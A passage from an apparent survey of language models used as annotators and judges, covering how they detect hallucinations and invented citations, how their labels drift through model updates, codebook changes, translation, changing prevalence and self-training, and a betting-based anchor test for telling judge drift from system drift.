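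The gap between detecting and classifying also appears in work on code. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked 17 models for programs that nobody could write, for instance because the request named a software package that does not exist. The right response was usually to refuse. They mixed in similar requests that were possible and collected 6,137 responses, which Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled. For each response, Claude chose among three outcomes: hallucination, refusal and correct answer. It sorted the hallucinations further by behaviour:

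- confident fabrication, with no warning to the user
- hedged compliance, where the response gives a warning but supplies the invented code anyway
- task substitution, where the code solves a different problem
- degenerate output, such as a skeleton or no answer at all

Dasu and colleagues labelled 138 responses themselves and agreed with Claude on the outcome for 94% of them (kappa 0.91). Claude labelled 47 responses as hallucinations, and 42 of those labels were right, a precision of 0.89. However, Claude and the researchers agreed on the behaviour in only 28 of those 42 responses (67%). The researchers therefore call their results on behaviour indicative rather than exact, including the finding that 66% of all the hallucinations were confident fabrications.

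The 94% figure is probably higher than a detector would achieve on an ordinary corpus. With each request, Claude received a note explaining why the request was impossible, which effectively gave it the answer. The researchers first labelled the responses without seeing Claude's labels, but they re-examined every disagreement before calculating the figure. This gave them a chance to move towards Claude's answer, but no reason to reconsider the cases where they already agreed.

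Claude had less difficulty labelling how each hallucination showed up in the code, based on the earliest stage at which ordinary programming tools would catch it. Code might fail to parse, parse but call something that does not exist, or run normally while a comment makes a false claim about it. Claude agreed with a person who independently labelled 30 responses on 29 of them. A reader can test which of these categories applies, whereas telling hedged compliance from confident fabrication requires deciding how much of a warning is enough. The wording of the codebook may matter as much here as the model's ability.

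Bianchi and colleagues' categories fall between these two cases. Their reviewers judged 84% of the category labels correct. If that share applies to the confirmed mistakes, about 70% of the 316 flags were both real and in the right category. The checker did worse at suggesting corrections. It proposed 207 fixes for 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of them worked, so it corrected 65% of the mistakes.

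The checker and the reviewers also differed on which mistakes were substantive. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the reviewers marked 86. Only 62 mistakes were on both lists.

| | Reviewers: substantive | Reviewers: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: substantive | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Checker: minor | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| Total | 86 | 177 | 263 |

The checker and the reviewers agreed on whether a mistake was serious for 225 of the 263 mistakes (86%, kappa about 0.66). A reader who looked only at the mistakes the checker marked as substantive would miss 24 of the 86 that the reviewers considered serious. One of those was a false statement about matrices in a proof, which the checker had marked as minor. The reviewers also sometimes disagreed with one another about seriousness, so part of the gap comes from the unclear category rather than the model.

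### When the detector applies a different definition

Some false positives occur because the detector correctly applies a different definition of hallucination from the one intended. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines tests in which one language model judges whether another has hallucinated by comparing its answer with a short reference answer. The judge can apply either of two definitions. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if any claim in it goes beyond what the reference supports. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific detail is false.

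Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics, and the reference answer is "Barcelona". The answer "Barcelona, the capital of Catalonia" adds a true detail that is not in the reference. This answer is a hallucination under the first definition but correct under the second.

The researchers collected 900 answers from three small models to 300 questions. One person labelled all 900 for factual correctness, looking things up where the reference was not enough. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Seven language models then judged the same answers, with a prompt for each definition. The table adds up the errors of four of these judges over all 900 answers, 499 of which the first person labelled as correct.

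| Judge | False positives, faithfulness prompt | False negatives, faithfulness prompt | False positives, correctness prompt | False negatives, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

Changing the prompt had the largest effect on GPT-5.4. Mistral-7B, one of the small models, wrote 300 answers, of which 147 were correct. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of the correct answers and missed none of the incorrect ones, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.02. With the correctness prompt, it wrongly flagged 40 correct answers and missed 17 incorrect ones in the same set, and kappa rose to 0.62.

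Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers removed the extra details from a set of answers, the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. They also tested longer and shorter versions of both prompts on GPT-5-mini, and changing the definition made a detectable difference but changing the length did not.

A clearer definition didn't help every judge. Llama-3-8B, the weakest of the four, went from flagging too much to missing most of the hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 changed little, apparently because it already allowed true additions under the faithfulness prompt. Two models may apply the same instruction differently, so a project needs to test each one against human labels made under the project's intended definition.

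The faithfulness definition is still useful because it would catch GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported celebrity labels, nearly all of which a judge looking for false statements would have passed. Valjakka and colleagues' false positives arose in the opposite way, when a judge looking for support rejected true statements. Their counts also depend mainly on one person's labels, and would have been very different if that person had been asked to apply the faithfulness definition.

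### What counts as an invented citation?

People who agree to look for the same thing may still disagree about what counts as an example of it. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that check reference lists for citations invented by language models. Its benchmark has 2,526 entries, some genuine and the rest containing one of 14 kinds of error. In ten of these kinds, the cited work does not exist, while in the other four it exists but is described inaccurately, for example with the wrong conference or with some authors left out.

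The researchers scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes into account true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. It is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The best tool scored 0.941. It looks up each citation in databases, then passes the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Kim and colleagues then rescored the tools, counting a flag on a real but badly described work as a false positive. The best tool's score fell to 0.668. Its decisions were the same, but it had flagged 138 of the 139 disputed entries in the test set, and all of those flags now counted against it. Calculated from the published rates, its precision fell from about 97% to about 71%. A more cautious tool that used only the databases fell from 0.738 to 0.688 and took first place. When the researchers left out the disputed entries, the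 original winner stayed ahead, by 0.936 to 0.845. They had developed the database tool alongside the benchmark, so both tools' scores are probably too high, but the ranking still changed with the definition.

Conferences that screen papers for invented citations also disagree about what counts as one. ICML, a machine learning conference, told its organisers in 2026 to count a citation as hallucinated only if they could find no document with a similar title. ICLR, another machine learning conference, also counted citations of real documents if the details were seriously wrong. A third conference, ACL, made hallucinated references grounds for rejecting a paper but did not define them. Citing a real paper under the wrong conference could therefore count as a hallucination at ICLR but not at ICML.

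Most of the tools would create a lot of work under any definition. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 48% of the bad citations and 5% of the good ones. If 2% of the citations in submitted papers were bad, about 16% of its flags would be correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 91% of the bad citations but also 70% of the good ones, so about 2.6% of its flags would be correct under the same assumption.

The false flags had several causes:

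- **Missing records.** Models with access to databases tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no match, although each database omits many real papers.
- **Recent papers.** GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine citations from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, most of which its training data probably did not cover. When several models checked genuine biomedical papers from 2026, 89% of their false flags gave the date as the reason, for example by calling 2026 "in the future".
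- **Prompt wording.** On a sample of 150 citations, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58% to 21%, though it also found fewer of the bad citations.

An audit of the benchmark found 52 real papers that the researchers had wrongly labelled as hallucinated. When three language models judged the same papers without seeing the labels, their majority vote was right for 33% of them, counting "uncertain" as a flag. The majority vote was right for 97.5% of 80 hallucinated citations from real publications. The models often wrongly flagged the same real papers, so a second model may not catch the first one's mistakes.

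### Subtracting the ordinary errors

A project that only needs to know how common something is can sometimes estimate its false positives without checking each flag. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, too many for people to read. They searched for each cited title in large databases and found a match for 95.1%. Treating every unmatched reference as invented would have flagged about 5.4 million references.

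Many of those references were to websites, news articles and other sources that academic databases do not cover, and for others the software had extracted the title badly. The researchers used a language model to remove the non-academic sources, which cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again lowered it to 1.54%. They then searched for the remaining titles on Google Scholar and kept those they still could not verify.

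Even this final group contained ordinary errors, such as garbled titles and real works that no database lists. To estimate how many, Zhao and colleagues looked at papers from before language models came into wide use. A reference from 2021 that matches nothing is very unlikely to be a chatbot's invention, so the unmatched share in those years measures how often the method fails for other reasons. That share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. The researchers attribute the rise to language models:

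invented share ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

If 1.0% of references had no match before and 1.4% have none now, the estimated share of invented references is 0.4%. The actual calculation applies the same principle using a regression. By August 2025, the estimate ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, a repository used mainly by social scientists. The researchers estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references across the four collections studied.

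The method relies on ordinary errors staying about as common as before. If authors began citing more websites, or databases fell behind in listing new papers, the excess would include real references. The timing fits the researchers' explanation, and fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44). The total is conservative because the search uses only titles, which leaves out most of the disputed cases in HALLMARK, where the work exists but the details are wrong.

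The subtraction gives a total but doesn't show which references are false alarms. If 1.4% of references are unmatched and 1.0% would have been unmatched anyway, about seven in ten of the unmatched ones are false alarms. The subtraction can correct a published percentage, but if a dataset lists individual cases, someone still has to check each one. The method also requires a period or collection in which what the detector looks for could not have occurred. Bianchi and colleagues had no such baseline for their checker, because researchers made mistakes in papers long before language models existed.

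## In what ways do labels drift?

Zhao and colleagues' subtraction works only if ordinary errors stay about as common from one year to the next. Any project that compares early labels with late ones, or combines them, makes a similar assumption. This assumption can fail when somebody changes the labeller or the codebook, when the text changes after people have labelled it, when the world the text describes changes, or when a model learns from its own earlier labels.

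### The labeller changes

A project that rents a model requests it by a name, such as "GPT-4", and the provider decides which version runs under that name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions in March and again in June. They found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and the provider had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. Another study compared an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 on 18 biases in managers' decisions and found largely consistent answers, so a new version does not affect every task.

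Those models are obsolete, but providers still work the same way. *Auditing a Moving Target* separates version drift, in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind the name. In both cases, nothing in the older labels shows that they came from a different labeller.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured what an update can do to scores. They used three families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, so they knew exactly which version had produced each score. The old and new versions rated the same machine learning research proposals under the same instructions. Zhang and Yang describe a model's score for an item as:

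score = g(w · z + b)

Here z stands for the model's assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and w for the weight of each criterion. The constant b makes the model stricter or more lenient, and g turns the total into a number on the scale. An update that changes only b raises or lowers every score but keeps the ranking, so a conversion from old scores to new ones can correct for the change. If w changes, some items swap places, and no conversion can recover the new ranking because two items with the same old score may now have different scores. If g becomes flat, nearly every item gets the same score.

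| Update | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs of items with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen update as mainly a change in b. Even so, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Some of that turnover is random, because repeated runs of the same version did not match perfectly either.

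The average is most misleading for Mistral. By that measure the new version is slightly more generous, but it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. The failure came in turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same version had no such problem when it rated computer code. Testing a model on one task may therefore reveal little about how it performs on another.

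Scores can shift when a newer version of a model replaces an older one. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions. In every pair, the two versions' scores differed by more than chance would explain, and the largest gap was 133 points. A school that switched from the old version to the new one between years could record a 133-point fall even if its students wrote equally well.

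The provider of one of Sunkavalli's models also restricted access to it after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones. All 12 models ran on a single hosting platform, so the gaps may partly reflect changes in the software that serves the models.

For category labels, the size of the effect depends on how much judgement the categories require. In *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026*, Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 3,360 sponsored segments in YouTube videos likely to reach children. GPT-5.6 Luna then independently labelled 504 of them. The models agreed on the type of offer, such as physical goods or digital services, in 94.4% of cases. They chose the same set of product categories in 66.3% and the same set of legal warning flags in 44.4%. Matching a whole set is harder than matching one label, but the models also disagreed on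 individual flags. GPT-5.4 flagged 118 of the 504 segments for inadequate disclosure of the advertising, and Luna agreed on only 20 of those.

Luna also flagged a misleading claim in 128 segments where GPT-5.4 did not. If the organisers had switched models halfway through, their data would probably have shown inadequate disclosure becoming rarer and misleading claims becoming more common. The comparison can't show which model was right, because the organisers did not publish human labels for the same segments.

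Prompts and settings can have similar effects. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) compared differently worded prompts with the same meaning and found that labels varied significantly on tasks that call for interpretation, which can affect a study's findings. Imran and Zaman give the example of replacing "bug fix" with "defect repair". A project that rewords its prompt partway through may therefore label later items differently from earlier ones.

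The main decoding setting is temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token. At temperatures near zero, repeated runs differ little. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, report F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 for three runs of the open-weight model Gemma 4 on political advertisements. Runs with similar scores can still get different items wrong, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend checking individual labels too.

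Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also discuss an earlier study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who repeated the same labelling tasks over several months. Labels from commercial models varied more between rounds than labels from online workers did, while an open-weight model run on the researchers' own computer varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several models with a single pool of workers, and that several pools might have varied just as much. But they agree that researchers should prefer models they can save and run again.

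The usual precaution with a commercial model is to request a dated version. Models with names ending in "latest" are updated silently, according to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera. But a dated version may also change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, using the same dated version of GPT-4o. An effect that averaged 1.176 in May was exactly zero in every June run. The researchers infer that the provider changed the model without notice, but they could not confirm this, and it is only one case.

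When a new labeller takes over, the labels usually shift abruptly on a particular date, across all sources of text at once. A second model can make this shift harder to interpret. *Who Drifted* points out that if a model supplies the reference labels, an update to that model can look like a fault in the system being tested.

### The codebook changes

People also change their minds about what a category means. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this criteria drift after watching nine software practitioners grade the names of people, companies and other entities that a language model had extracted from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked results good or bad, while a tool called EvalGen searched for automatic checks that matched their marks.

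The participants needed criteria to grade the results, but they worked out many of those criteria while grading. Five of the nine added criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of mistakes and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, and marked any result with an exception as bad. After seeing more results, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another participant had to reconsider what the rule about hashtags meant after noticing that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

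If the rule for "good" changes during a session, the label means something different at the end than it did at the beginning. Suppose that 60% of results contain only proper nouns and another 25% contain mostly proper nouns. If the first rule accepts only the former group and the second accepts both, the share marked good rises from 60% to 85%. A project that changes rules halfway through 1,000 results will report about 72.5%, which is wrong under both rules, and a chart of its labels will show a 25-point improvement in a model that has not changed.

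When definitions change, labels drift only in the affected categories, which helps to distinguish this drift from the effect of a new model version. The shift in labels should coincide with an edit to the codebook, but people often revise a rule in their heads without writing it down. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants instead kept giving bad marks to results that no longer seemed bad, to stay consistent with earlier marks. To measure unwritten changes, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of an irritating figure of speech in research papers, gave each labeller 40 early items again under new identifiers.

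Seeing more items does not always make the criteria better. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching, ordinary users of advice in those fields, and five language models to write criteria twice, first after reading only the prompt and then after reading a model's answer. The criteria changed between the two stages, as Shankar and colleagues had found, and those from all three sources became more alike because they all described features of the answer. Criteria based on what an answer contains make it harder to notice what it leaves out. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have corrected a rule that was too strict, or lowered their standard to what the model could manage.

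A revision is more clearly an improvement when the original definition was vague. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts for whether they discussed an adversary's domestic politics, using a codebook based on the short description in a published article. Agreement among the three researchers was about 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two labellers. They then wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, agreement rose to 0.64.

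The researchers had written the new rules themselves and already knew the texts, so some improvement was likely. However, most of the recent models they tested, which had neither advantage, also agreed with them more often under the new codebook. Two older, smaller models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complicated for them. A codebook that is better for people may therefore require a more capable annotator model.

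A revised definition has to fit the concept the study is meant to measure better than the old one did, and higher agreement alone doesn't show that it does. A rule to answer "no" whenever a text is unclear would make labellers agree more often, but Nakamura and colleagues warn that it could move the labels away from that concept. The project has to apply the new definition to the items it has already labelled as well as to the new ones.

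Relabelling data after a definition changes used to take the most work, but an annotator model makes it much easier. After reviewing samples with a legal expert, Bertaglia and colleagues narrowed their flag for directly urging children to buy something. The new definition required language that pressures a child to make the purchase happen, so an instruction to click on a link no longer counted. They then reran GPT-5.4 for that flag using only the brand name and the transcript, whereas the first run had also included the linked sales page and the video's description. The new labels therefore differ from the old ones in their evidence as well as their definition. People still have to spend time revising any human reference labels made under an old definition.

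### The text changes under a fixed label

A correct label can become wrong when the text changes. Bertaglia and colleagues call an advertisement undisclosed if there is no disclosure in the transcript, the description or YouTube's "Includes paid promotion" notice. On 17 July 2026, that notice was absent from 45.5% of the videos. If a creator adds a disclosure the following week, a stored "undisclosed" label becomes wrong. Edits can also make a model less accurate. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) kept questions the same while their reading passages changed, and found that accuracy fell as the passages moved further from their earlier meaning.

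Translation is a more drastic change. Researchers who work in languages with few labelled datasets often translate an English dataset and keep its labels. Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation*, tested whether the labels still fit after translation. They used English tweets from two datasets, one labelled for four levels of depression and the other for three kinds of irony and a non-ironic category. Six systems, including Google Translate and four language models, translated the tweets into Bengali and Greek.

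A panel of three models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and DeepSeek V3) then labelled the translations by majority vote, and native speakers reviewed the ambiguous cases. The table gives the share of translated tweets whose new label matched the original, averaged over the six systems.

| Original label | Bengali | Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Not depressed | 49% | 48% |
| Mildly depressed | 52% | 51% |
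| Moderately depressed | 58% | 59% |
| Severely depressed | 85% | 85% |
| Not ironic | 51% | 54% |
| Irony by clash (words contradict the intended meaning) | 63% | 68% |
| Situational irony | 25% | 27% |
| Other irony | 2% | 3% |

Kabir and colleagues call these figures preservation rates and attribute the losses to translation. They do not report having the same panel label the untranslated English tweets, so the figures also include any disagreement between the panel and the people who labelled the tweets originally. The missing test would separate the two:

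loss from translation ≈ agreement on the English tweets − agreement on the translations

If the panel had matched 55% of the original "not depressed" labels in English, translation into Bengali would account for only about 6 of the 51 percentage points lost.

Several results suggest that disagreement accounts for much of the loss. "Other irony" had a rate of 4% or less for every system in both languages. Six systems are unlikely to have all removed nearly every trace of it, so the panel probably seldom used that category in any language. Kabir and colleagues also translated product reviews, which they expected to depend little on culture. About 90% or more of the positive and negative labels survived, but fewer than half of the neutral ones did. The original labels came from star ratings, with three stars counted as neutral, and a three-star review often reads as a complaint in English too.

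Translation does alter some labels, because the results depend on the translation system. In Bengali, 30% of the non-ironic labels and 82% of the irony-by-clash labels survived with Google Translate, compared with 62% and 47% with Llama 3.3. The tweets, the original labels and the panel were the same, so the difference must come mostly from the translations.

The gap between the languages is harder to interpret. Irony by clash survived more often in Greek than in Bengali, by about 4.5 points on average. Kabir and colleagues suggest that Greek humour is closer to that of English speakers. The panel may also understand Greek better.

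The native speakers described how a translation can change a label. In one condition, the researchers told the models to translate from the viewpoint of a person from the country in question. "I feel uneasy" became the equivalent of "this is driving me crazy", which sounds more severe, and "suicide" became "dark thoughts", which sounds milder. Across all the data, the labels were only very slightly less accurate with this instruction than with plain translation.

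Label totals can hide this form of drift. In the depression data, the shares of the four labels stayed fairly close to the originals even though many individual tweets had changed label, but in the irony data the shares were badly distorted. Some tweets were also lost because Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 refused to translate them. About 60% of the refused tweets in the depression dataset carried the "severely depressed" label, so a project that drops refusals would lose mostly severe cases.

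### The world changes

The share of cases in a corpus depends on what people write and on what counts as a case:

P(case) = Σ P(text) × P(case | text)

The prevalence of a label is the sum of P(text) × P(case | text) over all kinds of text, where P(text) is the share of the corpus made up of a given kind of text and P(case | text) is the probability that text of that kind is a case. If spammers give up, P(text) falls for spam, and the prevalence of spam falls although its definition is the same. If a harmless word becomes an insult, P(case | text) changes for posts containing the word, even if people keep writing the same posts.

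The two changes affect a detector very differently. The earlier million-item corpus had a prevalence of 1%. Its detector found 95% of true cases and wrongly flagged 3% of the other items.

The middle column of figures below shows what happens if prevalence falls to 0.2%. In the last column, prevalence starts at 1% and the text stays the same, but 5,000 items that used to be harmless now count as cases. The detector still treats them as harmless, so it flags only 3% of them.

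| | At the start | Prevalence falls to 0.2% | 5,000 more items count as cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10,000 | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| True cases flagged | 9,500 | 1,900 | 9,650 |
| False flags | 29,700 | 29,940 | 29,550 |
| All flags | 39,200 | 31,840 | 39,200 |
| Precision | 24% | 6% | 25% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% | 64% |

When prevalence falls, precision drops from 24% to 6%, even though the detector is as good as before. Reviewers who used to find one true case in every four flags now find one in about seventeen, and may conclude that the model has got worse. The number of flags is also misleading, because it falls by only 19% while the number of true cases falls by 80%. This happens because about three in four flags were false to begin with and the number of harmless items has hardly changed.

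The calculation holds only if the remaining cases are as easy to recognise as before. A crackdown on abuse might remove the most blatant posts first and leave the subtle ones, in which case recall would fall too.

When the definition of a case changes but the text stays the same, the detector produces the same 39,200 flags. Its precision rises slightly because 150 of the false flags have become correct, but it now misses more than a third of the true cases. People who review only the flagged items would not find the problem, since almost all the new cases are among the unflagged ones.

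This differs from criteria drift because it can happen without the researchers changing their minds. A codebook that defines a category as "insults" can keep its wording while more words come to be used as insults. Categories based on law can drift in the same way. Bertaglia and colleagues' flags refer to European Union rules on advertising, so an amendment could change the right label for an unchanged video.

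Medicine has dealt with the effects of drift for longer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* cites studies of clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of some outcome. These models' performance can deteriorate significantly in use unless someone regularly recalibrates or revalidates them.

### A model learns from its own labels

People often have time to label only a small part of a dataset. In self-training, a model learns from that part, labels the rest, and then trains again on both the human labels and its own. This cycle may repeat many times. If the model mislabels sarcastic praise as sincere in the first round, those errors become training examples in the second, and the new model is more likely to repeat them.

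Most projects try to prevent this by accepting only labels the model gives with high confidence, but this filter can cause drift even when every accepted label is correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unlabelled items belong to a rare category, and the model labels 60% of the common items and 30% of the rare ones with high confidence. The project then adds 540 common items and 30 rare ones to its training data. The rare category makes up 10% of the original items but only 5.3% of the new labels. A model trained on these labels will tend to be less confident about rare items, so the next round may accept even fewer.

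*Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) found this imbalance in photographs of the sky. Between 94.6% and 97.7% of the accepted labels were correct, depending on how many human labels the model started with. But clear skies were always over-represented among them, and mixed skies, which are harder to classify, always under-represented. Adding these labels gave no consistent gain over training for longer on the human ones, mainly because they added little that the model had not already learned.

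A project can counteract the imbalance by setting different confidence thresholds for different categories. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026), which used self-training on tweets by members of the US Congress, tracked each class's share of the added labels. After one round, the model's average confidence was 0.94 for one class and 0.87 for another. The class with lower confidence made up 10% of the added labels in an early round and 17% in a later one. The paper recommends giving rare classes more weight in training and, in extreme cases, limiting how many labels are added for each class.

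The errors tend to be concentrated where the first model was weak. *LFreeDA* (2025) used a Windows malware detector's own labels to update it after the malware had changed. Overall, 77% of the selected labels were correct, but accuracy varied widely between malware families and was lowest in those the first model had classified badly. In some families, the retrained model therefore learns mostly from wrong labels, despite the 77% average.

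Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, followed labels over repeated rounds. Their model learned to produce speech with a particular emotion or with stress on a particular word. It started with a small set of labelled recordings, inferred labels for the rest, trained on both sets and repeated the process. The researchers found that this repetition could make the labels more accurate than inferring them only once.

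Self-training therefore doesn't have to make labels worse, but earlier research had shown that running the loop indefinitely risks reinforcing their errors. One likely reason is that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorise individual errors later. Sanders and colleagues could tell good rounds from bad ones only because they had kept some correctly labelled recordings out of the loop. They chose the round that did best on those recordings and trained a new model on its labels.

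Related research has examined models that train on text or images generated by earlier models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) credits Taori and Hashimoto with showing that such loops can amplify biases already in a dataset. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reviews later findings, including that rare events eventually disappear from the models' output. It also describes a proof that keeping a fixed share of real data in every generation limits how far the models can drift, while training on generated data alone does not. These results do not transfer directly to self-training for labelling, where the items are real and only their labels come from the model, but they do give a reason to keep the original human labels in every round.

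A similar loop can arise without retraining. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend a "rolling window", in which the prompt includes the model's previous labels and an instruction to stay consistent with them unless a new text is clearly different. This is meant to make the labels depend less on the exact wording of the prompt. But an early mistake would become an example for later labels, and the instruction to be consistent would help preserve it.

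## How can drift be noticed while labelling is under way?

Suppose an annotator model labels 10% of a company's customer emails as complaints in May and 14% in June. Customers may be complaining more, or the model may be applying the label more freely after an update. Either change could produce the same monthly percentages.

An anchor set, whose emails and human labels stay the same, helps to show whether a rise in complaints comes from the model or from the new emails. If the model labels 20 of the anchor emails as complaints in May and 28 in June, the model has changed. If it labels the same 20 as complaints both times, the rise probably comes from the new emails.

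Sunkavalli used a small version of this check in the essay-marking study. Each model marked the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, partway through and at the end. The check detected the model whose provider had restricted access, because all 12 requests failed, but any failed request would have revealed that. It is harder to notice when a model still answers but labels differently.

### Turning the gap into evidence

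*Who Drifted*, by Yitao Li, uses the anchor set as a continuous test. In Li's setting, a company uses a strong language model to score its chatbot's answers, and needs to know whether a fall in scores is due to the chatbot or the scoring model. In a labelling project, the chatbot's answers correspond to the incoming data, and the scoring model corresponds to the annotator model.

After every few new items, a program picks one anchor at random, has the current model score it from 0 to 1, and calculates the gap between that score and the human one:

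gap = (model score − human score + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means that the two scores match, and a lower gap means that the model scored the item lower than the human did. For a yes-or-no label, the scores can be 1 and 0. The program compares each gap with a baseline, the average gap over all the anchors when monitoring began. A model that has always scored slightly higher than people therefore causes no alarm unless that difference changes.

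The test treats each anchor as a bet, an approach that *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains in general terms. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, before the model scores each anchor, that the gap will be below the baseline. If the model is unchanged, the bets are fair and no strategy can be expected to make money. If the model has become stricter, the gambler tends to win, so the gambler's wealth measures the evidence of a change:

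new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × (baseline − gap))

The size of the bet can depend only on earlier anchors. A second gambler bets that the gap will be above the baseline, which detects a model that has become more lenient. Each scoring criterion, such as helpfulness or correctness, has its own pair of gamblers.

Suppose the baseline is 0.50 and the model starts giving scores that are 0.10 lower, which moves the gap to 0.45. With a bet of 1, each anchor multiplies the first gambler's wealth by 1.05, so the wealth passes 100 units after about 95 anchors. Real gaps vary from item to item, which slows the growth, but the program can raise the bet as evidence builds up.

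The alarm goes off when any gambler's wealth reaches this threshold:

threshold = 2R / α

Here R is the number of criteria and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With five criteria and α at 10%, the threshold is 100. This threshold relies on Ville's inequality, a 1939 result that *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes as the theorem of gamblers' ruin. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with one unit has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. The ten gamblers together therefore have at most a 10% chance of causing a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues.

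### "None", "system" or "judge"

A separate process monitors the new items and raises an alarm when their scores fall well below the usual level. Li combines the two alarms into a verdict, in which "system" means the chatbot and "judge" means the scoring model.

| Alarm on new items | Alarm on anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Judge |
| Yes | Yes, earlier or at most W items later | Judge |
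| Yes | No, or more than W items later | System |

The waiting period W is needed because a stricter model also lowers the scores of new items, so the alarm for new items may go off first. A longer wait delays every "system" verdict. If both alarms go off within the period, the verdict is "judge" even if the chatbot has also got worse, because scores from a changed model are not good evidence about the chatbot.

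### How well it worked

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries, all with human ratings. There were 60 runs for each condition. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change after the 300th. The main set-up had 200 anchors and scored one after every five items.

Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash to imitate an unannounced version change. This raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The method reported "judge" as the source of the change in 60 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries, typically about 500 items after the change. No run attributed the change to the chatbot, but this was an easy test because the process that monitors new items responds only to falling scores, and the new model generally gave higher scores.

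All 60 runs also repeat the same version change on different random streams, so they do not show that the method would catch 60 different updates. Another comparison in the paper gives a detection rate of 97% and appears to leave out early alarms, so two of the alarms seem to have come before the change.

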